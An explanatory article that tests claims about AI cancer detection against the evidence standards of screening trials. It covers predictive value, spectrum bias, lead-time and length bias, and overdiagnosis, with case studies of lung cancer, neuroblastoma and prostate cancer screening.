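# Testing AI medical breakthrough claims by the standards of screening trials

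## How a test for early disease is judged

Medical Daily's *AI Is Now Detecting Cancer Years Before Doctors Can* (2026) reported that a model from the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, detected pancreatic cancer up to three years before diagnosis. AI here means software that learns from many past scans or blood samples which patterns go with disease. The idea behind it is screening, which is much older than the software. Screening means testing people who have no symptoms, in the hope of finding a disease while treatment can do more good than it would later.

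The US National Cancer Institute's *Cancer Screening Overview (PDQ®)*, a reference for doctors, gives two conditions for screening to help patients. The test must find at least some cancers before symptoms would have revealed them, and earlier treatment must leave at least some of those patients better off. A headline about how many years earlier a test finds disease concerns only the first condition. Trials have shown that screening for cervical, bowel, lung and breast cancer saves lives, although more than 1,300 women in their fifties must have mammograms (breast X-rays) to save one of them, according to the institute's *Crunching Numbers*. Other tests found more cancers, and found them earlier, without reducing the number of deaths.

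### What a positive result means

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears. Both describe how a test performs among people whose true condition is already known. Someone who has just tested positive does not yet know whether they have the disease, so they need the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who have it. This value depends on sensitivity, specificity, and the base rate, which is how common the disease is among the people tested.

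*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) uses an invented example. A family doctor is thinking of buying a test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and sore throats, about 10% of whom have a bacterial infection. In a study of the general population, the test had a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. For 1,000 patients, these figures give the following results:

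| | Has the infection | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags | 72 | 72 | 144 |
| Test clears | 28 | 828 | 856 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity comes from the column of infected patients (72 of 100) and specificity from the column of uninfected ones (828 of 900). The positive predictive value comes from the row of flagged patients: 72 of 144, or 50%. A positive result from a fairly good test is a coin toss. In general:

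Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The term added in the denominator counts the false alarms, and it grows as the disease gets rarer because there are more healthy people to flag by mistake. Suppose 1,000 people take the same test and 1% of them have the disease. The test flags about 7 of the 10 who are ill and 79 of the 990 who are not, so the positive predictive value falls to 8%. At one case per 1,000 people it falls below 1%, even though the test's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged.

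When a disease is rare, the share of a test's flags that are correct depends mostly on its specificity. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, a test that never misses a case still needs a specificity of 99.9% for half of its flags to be correct. At 99%, only about one flag in eleven is correct. AI that looks for pancreatic cancer on CT scans faces this problem. Repeated screening also makes a false alarm more likely for each person. Mammography wrongly flags between 5% and 10% of healthy women at each round. Even at 5%, if the errors were independent, about 40% of healthy women would have at least one false alarm in ten rounds. Some of them have a needle biopsy of a healthy breast as a result.

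### Why known patients flatter a test

The doctor in the invented case has also read another report on the same test. Its researchers compared 40 patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic, all with a confirmed bacterial infection, with 60 patients from the orthopaedic clinic. Sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. With those figures and a base rate of 10%, the formula gives a positive predictive value of 78%. The doctor would tell patients who tested positive that they very probably had a bacterial infection, but half of them would not have one.

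The doctor used the right base rate. The error is in the sensitivity and specificity, which depend on who is in the study, although students often learn them as fixed properties of a test. Ransohoff and Feinstein described this problem in 1978, and most epidemiologists call it spectrum bias.

Most diseases come in degrees, while a diagnosis is a yes or a no, and every measurement has some error. An error changes the diagnosis only if it moves someone across the dividing line, which happens mostly to people already near it. A study that recruits definite patients from a hospital ward and definitely healthy people from elsewhere leaves out nearly everyone near the line, so it can make a test look more accurate than it would be in screening. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of a pregnancy test tried at an antenatal clinic on visibly pregnant women and the friends who came with them.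 The test would do very well there, but worse among women in general, some of whom are only a few days pregnant. In their simulations, with 20% of people ill in both cases, the same kind of test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% when the underlying trait varied smoothly across the population, against 98% and 99% when the ill and the well formed two separate groups.

Cancer screening is meant to find small, early tumours, and a test's sensitivity to large, advanced tumours is a poor guide to how well it will detect early ones. Specificity measured in healthy volunteers is also a poor guide, since they tend to lack the cysts, inflammation and other benign conditions that cause false alarms.

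The size of the distortion varies, so no standard correction will turn a hospital figure into a screening figure. A review of 23 meta-analyses, which Usher-Smith and colleagues cite, found a significant link between base rate and accuracy in about one in three. Some measures can also improve outside the hospital. In the simulation with a smooth spread, a lower base rate reduced sensitivity but raised specificity.

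Researchers have a decent reason to use the case-control design anyway. If one person in 1,000 has a disease, a study needs about 100,000 volunteers to find 100 cases, while a hospital can supply 100 cases in a few months. In *Revisiting the place of diagnostic case-control studies*, Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues describe using the design to evaluate hearing tests at school entry because so few children had hearing impairment. They also report that methodologists do not recommend it beyond the first evaluation of a test. After that, the evidence has to come from the intended-use population, meaning the people on whom the test will be used.

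### Four extra years of knowing

A test's accuracy does not show whether anyone benefits from it. As evidence of benefit, companies, charities and politicians most often cite five-year survival, the share of patients alive five years after diagnosis.

Take a cancer that kills all its patients at 70. Doctors who wait for symptoms diagnose it at 67, and five years later every patient is dead, so five-year survival is 0%. Now a test finds the same cancer at 63. Five years later the patients are 68 and alive, so five-year survival is 100%. They die at 70, as before. No one has lived a day longer, and everyone has spent four more years as a cancer patient. (The National Cancer Institute uses a version in which the test finds the cancer at 60.)

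Lead time is how much earlier a test finds a disease than symptoms would have. If a test finds a cancer at age 63 that would have caused symptoms at 67, the lead time is four years. Lead-time bias makes survival after diagnosis look longer simply because the diagnosis came earlier. The bias remains even when treatment helps. If early treatment postpones death from 70 to 71, survival after diagnosis rises from three years to eight, but the patient lives only one year longer. Researchers cannot simply subtract each patient's lead time, because once the test has found a cancer, nobody can observe when symptoms would have appeared.

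Real comparisons go wrong in this way. In a 2007 advertisement, the American presidential candidate Rudy Giuliani said that the chance of surviving prostate cancer was 82% in the United States and only 44% in England. Gigerenzer and Wegwarth (2013), in *Five year survival rates can mislead*, point out that death rates from the disease were about the same in both countries. Wider use of the PSA blood test, which finds prostate cancer early, had inflated the American survival figure. They add that changes in survival and changes in death rates had a correlation of zero across the 20 most common solid cancers over about half a century.

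Many doctors make the same mistake. In a survey of 412 American primary care physicians, 76% accepted better five-year survival among people whose cancer a test had found as proof that the test saves lives. A similar share, 81%, accepted lower mortality in a randomised trial, which does prove it. Almost half (47%) thought it was enough that the test found more cancers. Governments can make the mistake too. *Deceptive measures of progress in the NHS long-term plan for cancer* criticises the English health service for promising 55,000 more five-year survivors a year, a target that earlier diagnosis could meet without postponing any deaths.

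### Slow tumours and harmless ones

Lead time would mislead even if all tumours grew at the same speed. Differences in growth speed add a second problem, length bias. Periodic tests catch slow-growing disease more often than fast-growing disease, so the cases they find would do better even if early detection didn't help.

In an invented example, 100 of 200 tumours are slow and can be detected for three years before symptoms start. The other 100 are fast and can be detected for only six months before symptoms. A perfect test once a year finds all the slow tumours but only the 50 fast ones whose six months include a test date. The other 50 become interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening round. If 80% of patients with slow tumours and 20% of those with fast ones live five years regardless of treatment, then five-year survival is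 60% among patients whose tumours the test found (90 of 150) and 20% among those with interval cancers (10 of 50). The test appears to have tripled survival, but survival across all 200 patients is 50%, the same as it would have been without the test.

Some tumours grow so slowly, if they grow at all, that the patient would die of something else without ever noticing them. Overdiagnosis is the detection of real disease like this, which would never have caused symptoms or death. It differs from a false alarm because a pathologist would confirm the cancer under a microscope. Overdiagnosis can greatly increase survival figures. In the National Cancer Institute's illustration, 1,000 people have cancers found through symptoms and 400 of them are alive five years later, a survival rate of 40%. A screening test then adds 2,000 people with harmless cancers, all of whom are alive five years later.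 The survival rate rises to 80% (2,400 of 3,000), although the number of deaths is still 600.

The example is deliberately extreme, and many cancers that screening finds do need treatment, but estimates suggest that 19% of the breast cancers it finds are overdiagnosed. For thyroid cancer, Cirillo (2024), in *Deceptive Measures of “Success” in Early Cancer Detection*, cites estimates of 90% of diagnoses in South Korea and 70% to 80% in the United States, Italy, France and Australia, where scans pick up tiny tumours that seldom progress. One sign of overdiagnosis is that diagnoses rise year after year while deaths stay flat. Overdiagnosed patients go through the operations, side effects and fear with no possible benefit, because their cancer would never have harmed them. They are also likely to be the test's most grateful supporters, since each of them had cancer, had treatment and is well.

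Overdiagnosis can also create a false stage shift. In a true one, fewer cancers are diagnosed at a late stage and more at an early stage. If 50 of 100 cancers are late-stage and a test adds 100 harmless early ones, the late-stage share drops from 50% to 25%, but 50 people still have late-stage cancer. Cirillo therefore wants late-stage cancers counted across the whole population, not reported as a percentage of those diagnosed. A fall in that count is better evidence, and some trials use it as a surrogate endpoint (a result measured early in place of the outcome that matters), though ovarian cancer shows that fewer deaths may not follow.

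### Counting deaths among everyone enrolled

Survival figures mislead because they measure time from diagnosis and include only people who are diagnosed, and a screening test changes both who is diagnosed and when. In a randomised trial, the test determines neither the starting point nor who is counted. Researchers enrol a large group of people and randomly assign them to an invitation to screening or to usual care. They follow both groups for years and compare cancer-specific mortality, which is deaths from the screened cancer divided by everyone in the trial group, not only those diagnosed.

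A randomised trial avoids lead-time bias because it follows people from the day they enrol rather than the day they are diagnosed. If a cancer kills at 70 whether or not it is found early, both groups lose the same people at the same age. Overdiagnosis cannot improve the result, because overdiagnosed patients were already in the denominator as healthy people and do not die of the cancer in either group. Randomisation removes length bias by giving both groups the same mixture of slow and fast tumours, and the trial also counts deaths from cancers that appear between screenings. People who volunteer for screening tend to take better care of their health, and would outlive those who don't even if the test were useless. Randomisation removes this bias too.

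*Methodologic Issues in the Evaluation of Early Detection Programs (2003)*, a textbook chapter, stresses that a screening trial measures the effect of an invitation to be tested. Some invited people never come, and some in the control group get tested elsewhere. If half of those invited stayed away, a test that cut deaths by 20% among people who attended would show a cut of only about 10%, and a small trial could miss it. Deaths from any single cancer are also rare in a group of healthy people. In Cirillo's example, a test halves a risk of 2 in 10,000. With 100,000 people in each half of the trial, that means 10 deaths instead of 20. Trials therefore have to be large, expensive and long, which makes it tempting to choose a quicker measure as the primary endpoint, the one result, fixed in advance, by which a trial is judged.

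Some critics think that even cancer-specific mortality makes screening look better than it is, and want trials to use all-cause mortality, which is deaths from any cause divided by everyone in the trial group. They have a point, because somebody has to decide what each person died of, and a death from heart failure brought on by chemotherapy may not count against the screening that led to the treatment. But according to the textbook chapter, committees can judge causes of death without knowing which group a person was in, and a trial would need more than a million people in each group to reliably detect an effect on all-cause mortality. That estimate looks too pessimistic as a general rule, since pooled trials of flexible sigmoidoscopy (inspecting the lower bowel with a camera) have shown a reduction in deaths from all causes, though pooled mammography trials have not.

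For a test aimed at one cancer, the workable standard is deaths from that cancer, with deaths from all causes also reported to check for hidden harm. Cancer accounts for a large share of all deaths, and Cirillo argues that all-cause mortality can be a fair measure for a blood test that screens for many cancers at once.

### The ladder from a good image to a longer life

Several steps separate a test that works in the laboratory from a patient who lives longer, and a claim can be true at one step and false at the next. Fryback and Thornbury arranged these steps in six levels in *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (1991). The right-hand column gives typical measures for AI products that read medical images.

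| Level | What a study shows | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical quality | The image or software is reliable | Error rate, repeatability |
| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | It separates the ill from the well | Sensitivity, specificity |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | It changes the doctor's diagnosis | Radiologists' accuracy with and without AI |
| 4. Treatment decisions | It changes what the doctor does | Change in treatment or follow-up examinations |
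| 5. Patient outcomes | Patients do better | Survival, illness, quality of life |
| 6. Society | The benefit justifies the cost | Cost per year of healthy life gained |

Success at each level is necessary for success at the levels above it, but does not guarantee it. An accurate program does not change the diagnosis if the radiologist had already seen the tumour or has learned to ignore the program's flags. A changed diagnosis does not help a patient whose cancer has no effective treatment. Randomised trials that count deaths belong to level 5, while a claim to detect disease "years before doctors" is at best about level 2.

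Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, applied the ladder to 173 AI products certified for sale in Europe, using papers published up to March 2023. They found no peer-reviewed evidence for 34% of the products, evidence only at levels 1 and 2 for 35%, and evidence at level 3 or above for 31%. That 31% includes products whose best study showed only that radiologists read scans better with the software than without it, so the share with proof of better patient outcomes must be smaller. Only 16% of the newer papers reported prospective studies, in which researchers plan the data collection in advance. Large trials in breast screening have appeared since, but Antonissen and colleagues regard breast imaging as the exception. *Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)*, a later adaptation of the ladder for AI, adds a seventh level, local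 efficacy, because a program that helped patients in one hospital may not do so in another with different scanners, staff and patients.

In a 1968 report for the World Health Organization (WHO), Wilson and Jungner listed ten criteria for a government deciding whether to offer a test to a whole population. The disease should be an important problem with a well-understood course and a recognisable early stage. There should be an accepted treatment, the facilities to provide it and an agreed policy on whom to treat. The test should be suitable and acceptable to the public. The cost should be in proportion to other medical spending, and the search for cases should be continuous. WHO's *A short guide to cancer screening* (2022) still directs policy-makers to the list.

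## Lung cancer: chest X-rays that lengthened survival and scans that cut deaths

Lung cancer kills more people worldwide than any other cancer, and most patients have advanced disease by the time doctors diagnose it. In 1971 the Mayo Clinic began a randomised trial, the Mayo Lung Project, to test whether frequent chest X-rays would save smokers' lives.

Doctors first X-rayed 10,933 male outpatients who smoked and checked their sputum (mucus coughed up from the lungs) for cancer cells. They excluded 91 men who already had lung cancer, and by 1976 they had randomised 9,211 of the rest. The clinic offered 4,618 men a free X-ray and sputum test every four months for six years, and the men kept about 75% of the appointments. It advised the other 4,593, the usual-care group, to have the same tests once a year but did not remind them.

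The trial ended in July 1983. In *Lung Cancer Mortality in the Mayo Lung Project* (2000), Marcus, Bergstralh and colleagues used national death records to follow the men to the end of 1996, a median of 20.5 years after they enrolled. In the table, a person-year is one man followed for one year.

| | Tests every four months | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancers diagnosed by July 1983 | 206 | 160 |
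| Five-year survival of those patients | 35% | 19% |
| Lung cancer deaths by end of 1996 | 337 | 303 |
| Lung cancer deaths per 1,000 person-years | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Deaths from any cause per 1,000 person-years | 32.5 | 31.8 |

Five-year survival nearly doubled, yet 7.3% of the men in the screened group died of lung cancer, compared with 6.6% in the usual-care group. The difference could easily be chance, so the trial does not show that X-rays did harm. The data are consistent with anything from a 5% cut in lung cancer deaths to a 30% increase. An earlier British trial had produced the same pattern. *Lung cancer screening: from imaging to biomarker* reports that five-year survival was 23% among patients whose cancer was found by X-ray and 6% in the control group, but death rates in the trial's two groups did not differ significantly.

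### Where the extra survivors came from

By July 1983 the screened group had 46 more lung cancers than the usual-care group. Nearly all of the excess consisted of early tumours that surgeons had removed, 83 against 41. The number of late-stage or unremoved cancers was no lower with screening, at 123 against 119. These cancers made up 60% of diagnoses in the screened group and 74% in the usual-care group, which looks like a stage shift but reflects the extra early tumours in the screened group.

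Five-year survival of 35% among 206 patients means about 72 survivors. If the 46 extra cancers were all harmless, removing them from both numbers would leave about 26 survivors among 160 patients, or roughly 16%, slightly worse than the 19% under usual care.

Whether the extra cancers were harmless is harder to establish, because lead time alone would also produce an excess for a while. Marcus and colleagues tested for lead time by measuring survival from the day each man enrolled instead of the day of diagnosis. The screened group's advantage remained, though ordinary length bias was still possible.

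If either explanation fully accounted for the extra tumours, similar tumours would eventually have caused symptoms in the usual-care group, and its total would have caught up after the X-rays stopped. Instead, Marcus and colleagues reported in the Journal of the National Cancer Institute (2006) that a later count was 585 lung cancers in the screened group and 500 in the usual-care group. Overdiagnosis would explain a lasting excess, since tumours that never cause symptoms go unnoticed in men who are not X-rayed, but not why the excess grew from 46 to 85 after screening ended. Edward Patz, who wrote the accompanying editorial, called the reason for the growth uncertain, and chance could account for it.

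Supporters of X-ray screening objected that the trial was too small. It initially had only a 48% chance of detecting a 20% cut in deaths, though the longer follow-up raised that to 88%. They also argued that X-rays in the usual-care group, where 72% of men reported having at least one during the trial years, could have hidden a benefit. Marcus and colleagues replied that X-rays frequent enough to do that would also have hidden the differences in diagnoses and survival. Another objection was that doctors might have been too quick to blame lung cancer for the death of a man known to have it. That error would have had to inflate the screened group's lung cancer deaths by 30% to hide a 20% benefit, but a comparison with an expert panel put the inflation at about 5%.

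The most interesting objection came from a reanalysis that adjusted deaths for the number of cancers in each group. Oncology NEWS International's *Reanalysis Suggests Mortality Advantage for Lung Cancer Screening* reported that, after this adjustment, X-rays did reduce deaths from the main type of lung cancer. The adjustment makes sense if the screened group happened to include more men who were going to get lung cancer, because equal deaths from more cancers would then suggest that screening helped. But if the X-rays created the extra cases through overdiagnosis, the adjustment brings back the error that counting deaths among everyone enrolled is meant to avoid. The two groups matched on age, smoking and deaths from other causes, which makes a chance imbalance less likely, but a trial with 160 cancers in one group cannot rule it out.

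The much larger Prostate, Lung, Colorectal and Ovarian trial (PLCO) randomised about 154,900 Americans aged 55 to 74, smokers and non-smokers, to annual chest X-rays for up to four years or to usual care. In *Screening by chest radiograph and lung cancer mortality*, Oken, Hocking and colleagues (2011) reported 1,213 lung cancer deaths in the X-ray group and 1,230 in the usual-care group over 13 years. The cancers were at similar stages in both groups. Attendance was at least 79% every year, and only 11% of the usual-care group had screening X-rays. Among the heavy smokers, lung cancer deaths were 6% lower with X-rays over six years, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A small benefit for them remains possible, but it would be far smaller than the Mayo survival figures suggested.

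### Scans that prevented deaths

By 2000 doctors had low-dose computed tomography (CT), which builds a three-dimensional picture of the lungs from many X-ray views taken in one breath. Early studies showed it found more small tumours than chest X-rays did. Marcus and colleagues warned that it would also find more harmless tumours, and asked for a randomised trial with lung cancer deaths as the endpoint before doctors adopted it.

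The US National Cancer Institute funded the National Lung Screening Trial (NLST), which enrolled 53,454 people aged 55 to 74 at 33 American medical centres. All had smoked at least 30 pack-years (the equivalent of a pack a day for 30 years), and former smokers had quit within the past 15 years. Half had three annual CT scans and the rest had three annual chest X-rays. The organisers gave the control group X-rays because PLCO was still comparing X-rays with ordinary care.

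*Reduced Lung-Cancer Mortality with Low-Dose Computed Tomographic Screening* (National Lung Screening Trial Research Team, 2011) reported 356 lung cancer deaths in the CT group and 443 in the X-ray group. The rates were 247 and 309 per 100,000 person-years, a reduction of 20%. Deaths from any cause were 6.7% lower with CT. Lung cancer caused about a quarter of all deaths in these heavy smokers, so preventing some of those deaths could show up in the total.

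The percentage makes the benefit to any one smoker sound larger than it was. Among people who had at least one test, about 13 per 1,000 died of lung cancer in the CT group and 16 per 1,000 in the X-ray group. Doctors had to scan 320 people to prevent one lung cancer death. The same team's *Lung Cancer Incidence and Mortality with Extended Follow-up* (2019) reported a relative reduction of only 8% after a median of 12.3 years, because nearly 700 more people in each group had died of lung cancer in the later years, many from tumours that developed after the scans had stopped. The absolute benefit was still 3.3 fewer lung cancer deaths per 1,000 people, so the CT scans had prevented deaths or at least postponed them for a decade. The difference in deaths from all causes was also about the same as before, 4.2 per 1,000, but with so many later deaths in both groups it was no longer statistically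 significant.

The Dutch and Belgian NELSON trial compared CT with no screening. Its main analysis covered 13,195 men, mostly aged 50 to 74, who smoked heavily or had quit within the past ten years. Half had scans at the start and one, three and five and a half years later. In *Reduced Lung-Cancer Mortality with Volume CT Screening in a Randomized Trial*, De Koning, van der Aalst and colleagues (2020) reported 2.50 lung cancer deaths per 1,000 person-years in the screened men and 3.30 in the control group after ten years, a reduction of 24%. That is between seven and eight fewer deaths per 1,000 men enrolled, more than in NLST, but the estimate is less precise because it is based on only 362 lung cancer deaths. Among the 2,594 women the reduction was 33%, but so few of them died of lung cancer that chance could explain it.

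The *European Code Against Cancer, 5th edition* cites a pooled analysis of eight trials, with about 91,000 participants, in which CT screening cut lung cancer deaths by 21% and deaths from any cause by 5%.

### Why the scan worked and the X-ray did not

NLST gives the best evidence of the reason because it ran both tests at the same time, in similar people and at the same hospitals. Improvements in surgery or drugs since the Mayo trial therefore cannot explain the difference between NLST's two groups.

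X-rays missed far more cancers than CT did. In the CT group, doctors diagnosed 649 lung cancers after a positive scan and 44 after a negative one. In the X-ray group the figures were 279 and 137, so X-rays missed a third of the cancers diagnosed in people who had just been screened. CT also found tumours early enough for surgery to help. The CT group had 520 stage I cancers, which are still confined to the lung, and the X-ray group had 289. Surgeons operated on more than 90% of the stage I patients in the CT group.

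Finding more early tumours would have meant little by itself, since the Mayo X-rays did that too. More importantly, the CT group had fewer late ones. By the end of 2009 it had 226 cancers at stage IV, when the disease has spread to distant organs, while the X-ray group had 335, so CT had caught some dangerous tumours before they spread. Webb, Berg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Considerations for using potential surrogate endpoints in cancer screening trials* that X-ray screening had lowered the proportion of lung cancers that surgeons could not remove, but not the number.

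Timing probably explains why CT scans cut deaths and chest X-rays did not. A tumour has to be fairly large to show on a chest X-ray, and the ribs and heart hide parts of the lung. Fast-growing tumours can go from invisible to incurable between two X-rays, even ones taken only four months apart, so the extra operable tumours that X-rays find are mostly slow-growing. In NLST, radiologists could flag a spot 4 millimetres across on a CT scan, which gave doctors more time to find a dangerous tumour while it was still operable.

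CT has similar limits. It rarely found small-cell lung cancer, a fast-growing type, at an early stage. Avoiding a late diagnosis also did not always save a life. In the extended follow-up of NLST, the CT group had 129 fewer stage IV cancers than the X-ray group but only 89 fewer lung cancer deaths, and some patients died of tumours that CT had caught early.

### False alarms and harmless tumours

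NLST classified any uncalcified spot of at least 4 millimetres as a positive result. Under that rule, 24.2% of CT scans were positive and 96.4% of the positives were false, so the positive predictive value was under 4% even among heavy smokers. For every 1,000 people offered three scans, about 390 had at least one positive result, and the scans found lung cancer in 24. Most people with false alarms had nothing worse than another scan. However, about six of every 1,000 people offered screening had a surgical procedure on the chest that found no lung cancer, while screening prevented roughly three lung cancer deaths.

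NELSON had far fewer false alarms with the same kind of scanner because it used a different rule for calling a scan positive. Software measured the volume of each spot, and when the result was unclear, radiologists repeated the scan to see how fast the spot was growing. Only 2.1% of scans were positive in the end, and 43.5% of those positives were cancer, so false alarms fell to 1.2% of scans. But 9.2% of scans had to be repeated before doctors could give a result, including nearly 20% in the first round.

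The NLST's estimate of overdiagnosis fell with longer follow-up. In the original results, the CT group had 119 more lung cancers than the X-ray group, equal to 18% of the cancers that CT had found. After a median of 11.3 years, the totals were 1,701 in the CT group and 1,681 in the X-ray group, and the estimate had fallen to 3%. The X-ray group had almost caught up, unlike the usual-care group in the Mayo trial, so most of the original excess was lead time. The estimate was still 79% for bronchioloalveolar carcinoma, a slow-growing type that pathologists have since renamed.

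The 3% figure may be too low, because the X-ray group may have had some overdiagnosis of its own. Fernández‐Sáenz, de la Torre‐Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Screening for lung cancer*, pooled three trials that compared CT with no screening and followed people for at least six years after the last scan. They estimated that 7% of the cancers were overdiagnosed, but the trials had only about 11,000 participants in total, and the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 24%. Another review, *Overdiagnosis in Lung Cancer Screening*, gives an overall figure of 29%, with a range from 12.9% to 67.2%. Its numbers are higher partly because it includes trials with short follow-up, in which some cancers that were simply found earlier are counted as overdiagnosed.

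All these figures come from people at high risk, and doctors in the large trials were told to check that a small spot was growing before they ordered a biopsy. Outside such trials, CT screening can have much worse results. *Association of Computed Tomographic Screening Promotion With Lung Cancer Overdiagnosis* examined cancer diagnoses among Asian women after CT screening began in 2004. Early-stage lung cancers increased more than sixfold and late-stage cancers did not decline, so virtually all the extra diagnoses were probably overdiagnosis. An earlier study found that CT detected lung cancer about as often in non-smokers as in smokers, although heavy smokers were some 20 times as likely to die of it.

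## Neuroblastoma and prostate cancer: tests that found harmless disease

The Mayo trial left some doubt about whether its extra lung cancers were harmless. The evidence is clearer for neuroblastoma, a nerve-cell cancer that usually appears before age six, because two large studies counted both the extra cancers and the deaths.

The National Cancer Institute's *Neuroblastoma Screening (PDQ®)* reports that 75% to 90% of neuroblastomas release breakdown products of the hormones norepinephrine and dopamine into the urine, so a laboratory can look for the cancer in a baby's urine sample. Early detection seemed likely to help. *Screening for Neuroblastoma Using Urinary Catecholamines* (Woods, 2021) reports that doctors cure about 90% of children diagnosed before 18 months. For children diagnosed between the ages of one and four, Testing Treatments' *Lessons from neuroblastoma screening* gives a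 five-year survival rate of about 55%.

Doctors in Kyoto began testing babies in 1973, and Japan extended the testing nationwide in the mid-1980s. Parents collected a urine sample at home when the baby was about six months old and posted it to a laboratory. Babies with unusually high results went to hospital for examination. *Mass screening for neuroblastoma in infants in Japan* (Sawada, Nakata and colleagues, 1984) reported 16 cancers among 281,939 babies, and 15 of the 16 children were alive. *Neuroblastoma Mass Screening* (Katanoda, 2016) reports that the survival rate of neuroblastoma patients in Kyoto rose from 17.1% to 72.2% after testing began. Between 1987 and 2000 laboratories tested 14.5 million babies, 85% of those eligible, and doctors diagnosed 2,084 neuroblastomas, according to *MYCN gene amplification is a powerful prognostic factor even in infantile neuroblastoma*. Japan had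 never systematically evaluated whether the test prevented deaths.

### Two studies with control groups

Some North American doctors wanted to start testing newborns at once, but Quebec set up a study instead. From 1989 it offered two urine tests to every child born there over five years, and researchers compared these children with 2.4 million born in the same period in parts of Canada and the United States that did no testing. Germany offered one test, at about one year of age, in six of its 16 states and used the other ten as controls. The German researchers chose that age because they suspected that six months was too early to catch the dangerous tumours. Neither study was randomised, but both compared whole regions, so careful parents' decisions to have their babies tested could not bias the comparison.

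Both teams published death rates in the same issue of the *New England Journal of Medicine* in April 2002. The German report was Schilling, Spix and colleagues' *Neuroblastoma screening at one year of age*. In the table, the German totals for cancers and deaths come from the final follow-up, Berthold, Spix and colleagues' *Neuroblastoma Screening at 1 Year of Age* (2021), and the Quebec figures come from Woods and the National Cancer Institute.

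| | Quebec | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Age at testing | 3 weeks and 6 months | About 1 year |
| Children offered the test | 476,603 | 2,581,188 |
| Share tested | 91% at 3 weeks, 74% at 6 months | 61% |
| Neuroblastomas | 118 (54.5 expected) | 13.4 per 100,000 births (controls 9.3) |
| Late-stage disease | 1.5 times the expected rate in older children | 3.7 per 100,000 tested children (controls 3.8) |
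| Deaths from neuroblastoma | 4.8 per 100,000 children (controls 3.3 to 5.3) | 3.5 per 100,000 births (controls 3.8) |

The tests found many more cancers, almost all at an early stage, but did not measurably reduce late-stage cases or deaths. The late-stage rate was higher in Quebec, though chance could explain this. In the German study, the test found cancer in 149 children, and 146 of them were alive when Schilling and colleagues reported. Another 55 children fell ill with neuroblastoma after a negative test, and 14 of them died. Survival was 98% among children whose cancer the test had found and 75% among those whose cancer it had missed, but the death rate from neuroblastoma was the same as in the states without testing.

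Schilling and colleagues estimated that screening overdiagnosed 7 of every 100,000 children tested. The test found about 10 cancers per 100,000 children, so roughly 70% of the cancers it found would never have harmed the child. Given the uncertainty in the estimate, the share could range from just under half to about 90%.

False alarms were common too, because the disease is rare. Only 8.4% of the children flagged in Germany had neuroblastoma, although the National Cancer Institute puts the specificity of the more precise versions of the test at about 99.9%. Quebec rechecked suspicious samples with a second method and reached a positive predictive value of 52%.

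### Tumours that vanish, and the end of the programme

Neuroblastoma is one of the few cancers that sometimes disappear without treatment. Japanese doctors who held off treating some small tumours saw them shrink. Woods, who led the Quebec study, explains that most of the cancers the test found would have regressed or been curable with surgery and mild chemotherapy anyway. The deadly tumours often carry extra copies of a gene called MYCN. Some do not release the substances the test detects, others grow too fast for a single test to catch, and some resist treatment even when small. The test therefore mostly found children who were going to survive, an extreme case of length bias and overdiagnosis.

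Those children still had surgery and sometimes chemotherapy. Science News' *No benefit from screening* (2002) reported that three German children died of complications of treatment for cancer that the test had found. Woods cites an estimate that the United States and Canada spared 9,200 children unnecessary treatment by waiting for the Quebec results.

In May 2003 Japan's health ministry asked a committee to reconsider the programme in light of the two studies. The committee recommended a halt three months later, and the testing stopped. Hisashige (2014) disagreed in *Effectiveness of Nationwide Screening Program for Neuroblastoma in Japan*, which compared 3.7 million children who had taken the test with 600,000 in the same areas who had not. By age six, about 15 per million of the tested children and 33 per million of the others had died of neuroblastoma. Hisashige also objected that Quebec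 had used a less accurate laboratory method than Japan's later one. The criticism of Quebec is fair, but Germany used the same method as Japan and found no benefit either.

The Japanese comparison is open to the same bias as any comparison of people who volunteer for screening with people who don't, because parents chose whether to have their babies tested. Earlier researchers, whose own comparison had shown a 72% reduction in deaths, planned to check whether untested children also died more often of other causes, but Katanoda reports that the ministry refused them access to the death certificates.

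Stopping the programme provided a better test. If testing had halved deaths, the national death rate should have risen by more than 80% once it ended, on Hisashige's figures. The National Cancer Institute cites a study that found very similar death rates in each age group from 1993 to 2014. Improving treatment could have hidden part of a rise that large, but hardly all of it. *Effects of the Cessation of Mass Screening for Neuroblastoma* (Ioka, Inoue and colleagues, 2016) used Osaka's regional cancer registry. It reports that diagnoses in babies under one rose from 3.0 to 17.6 per 100,000 births with testing, then fell to 3.9 after testing stopped, with no increase in advanced disease among older children. Presumably the babies who were no longer diagnosed still had tumours and recovered without anyone knowing.

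### A small benefit that took years to appear

Prostate cancer is the harder case because the test prevents some deaths. It measures the blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that the prostate makes. A high level can be a sign of cancer. The European Randomized Study of Screening for Prostate Cancer (ERSPC) began in 1993 in eight countries, and its main analysis covers 162,236 men aged 55 to 69. Researchers invited half of them (fewer in some countries) for a PSA test, usually every four years, and doctors took tissue samples from men with a level above 3 nanograms per millilitre.

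The first row of the table comes from the 2009 results, as reported in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Most of the rest comes from the trial's final analysis, *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening* (Roobol, de Vos and colleagues, 2025).

| Median follow-up | Reduction in prostate cancer deaths | Deaths prevented per 1,000 men invited | Men invited per death prevented | Extra men diagnosed per death prevented |
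|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 years | 20% | 0.7 | 1,410 | 48 |
| 16 years | 20% | 1.6 | 628 | 18 |
| 23 years | 13% | 2.2 | 456 | 12 |

The relative benefit shrank while the absolute benefit tripled. As in the lung scan trials, men in both groups continued to die of the disease after testing stopped, which probably diluted the relative benefit. The absolute benefit matters more to a man deciding whether to have the test, but it is still small. After 23 years, testing had prevented 2 prostate cancer deaths for every 1,000 men invited, and the invited group had had 30% more diagnoses.

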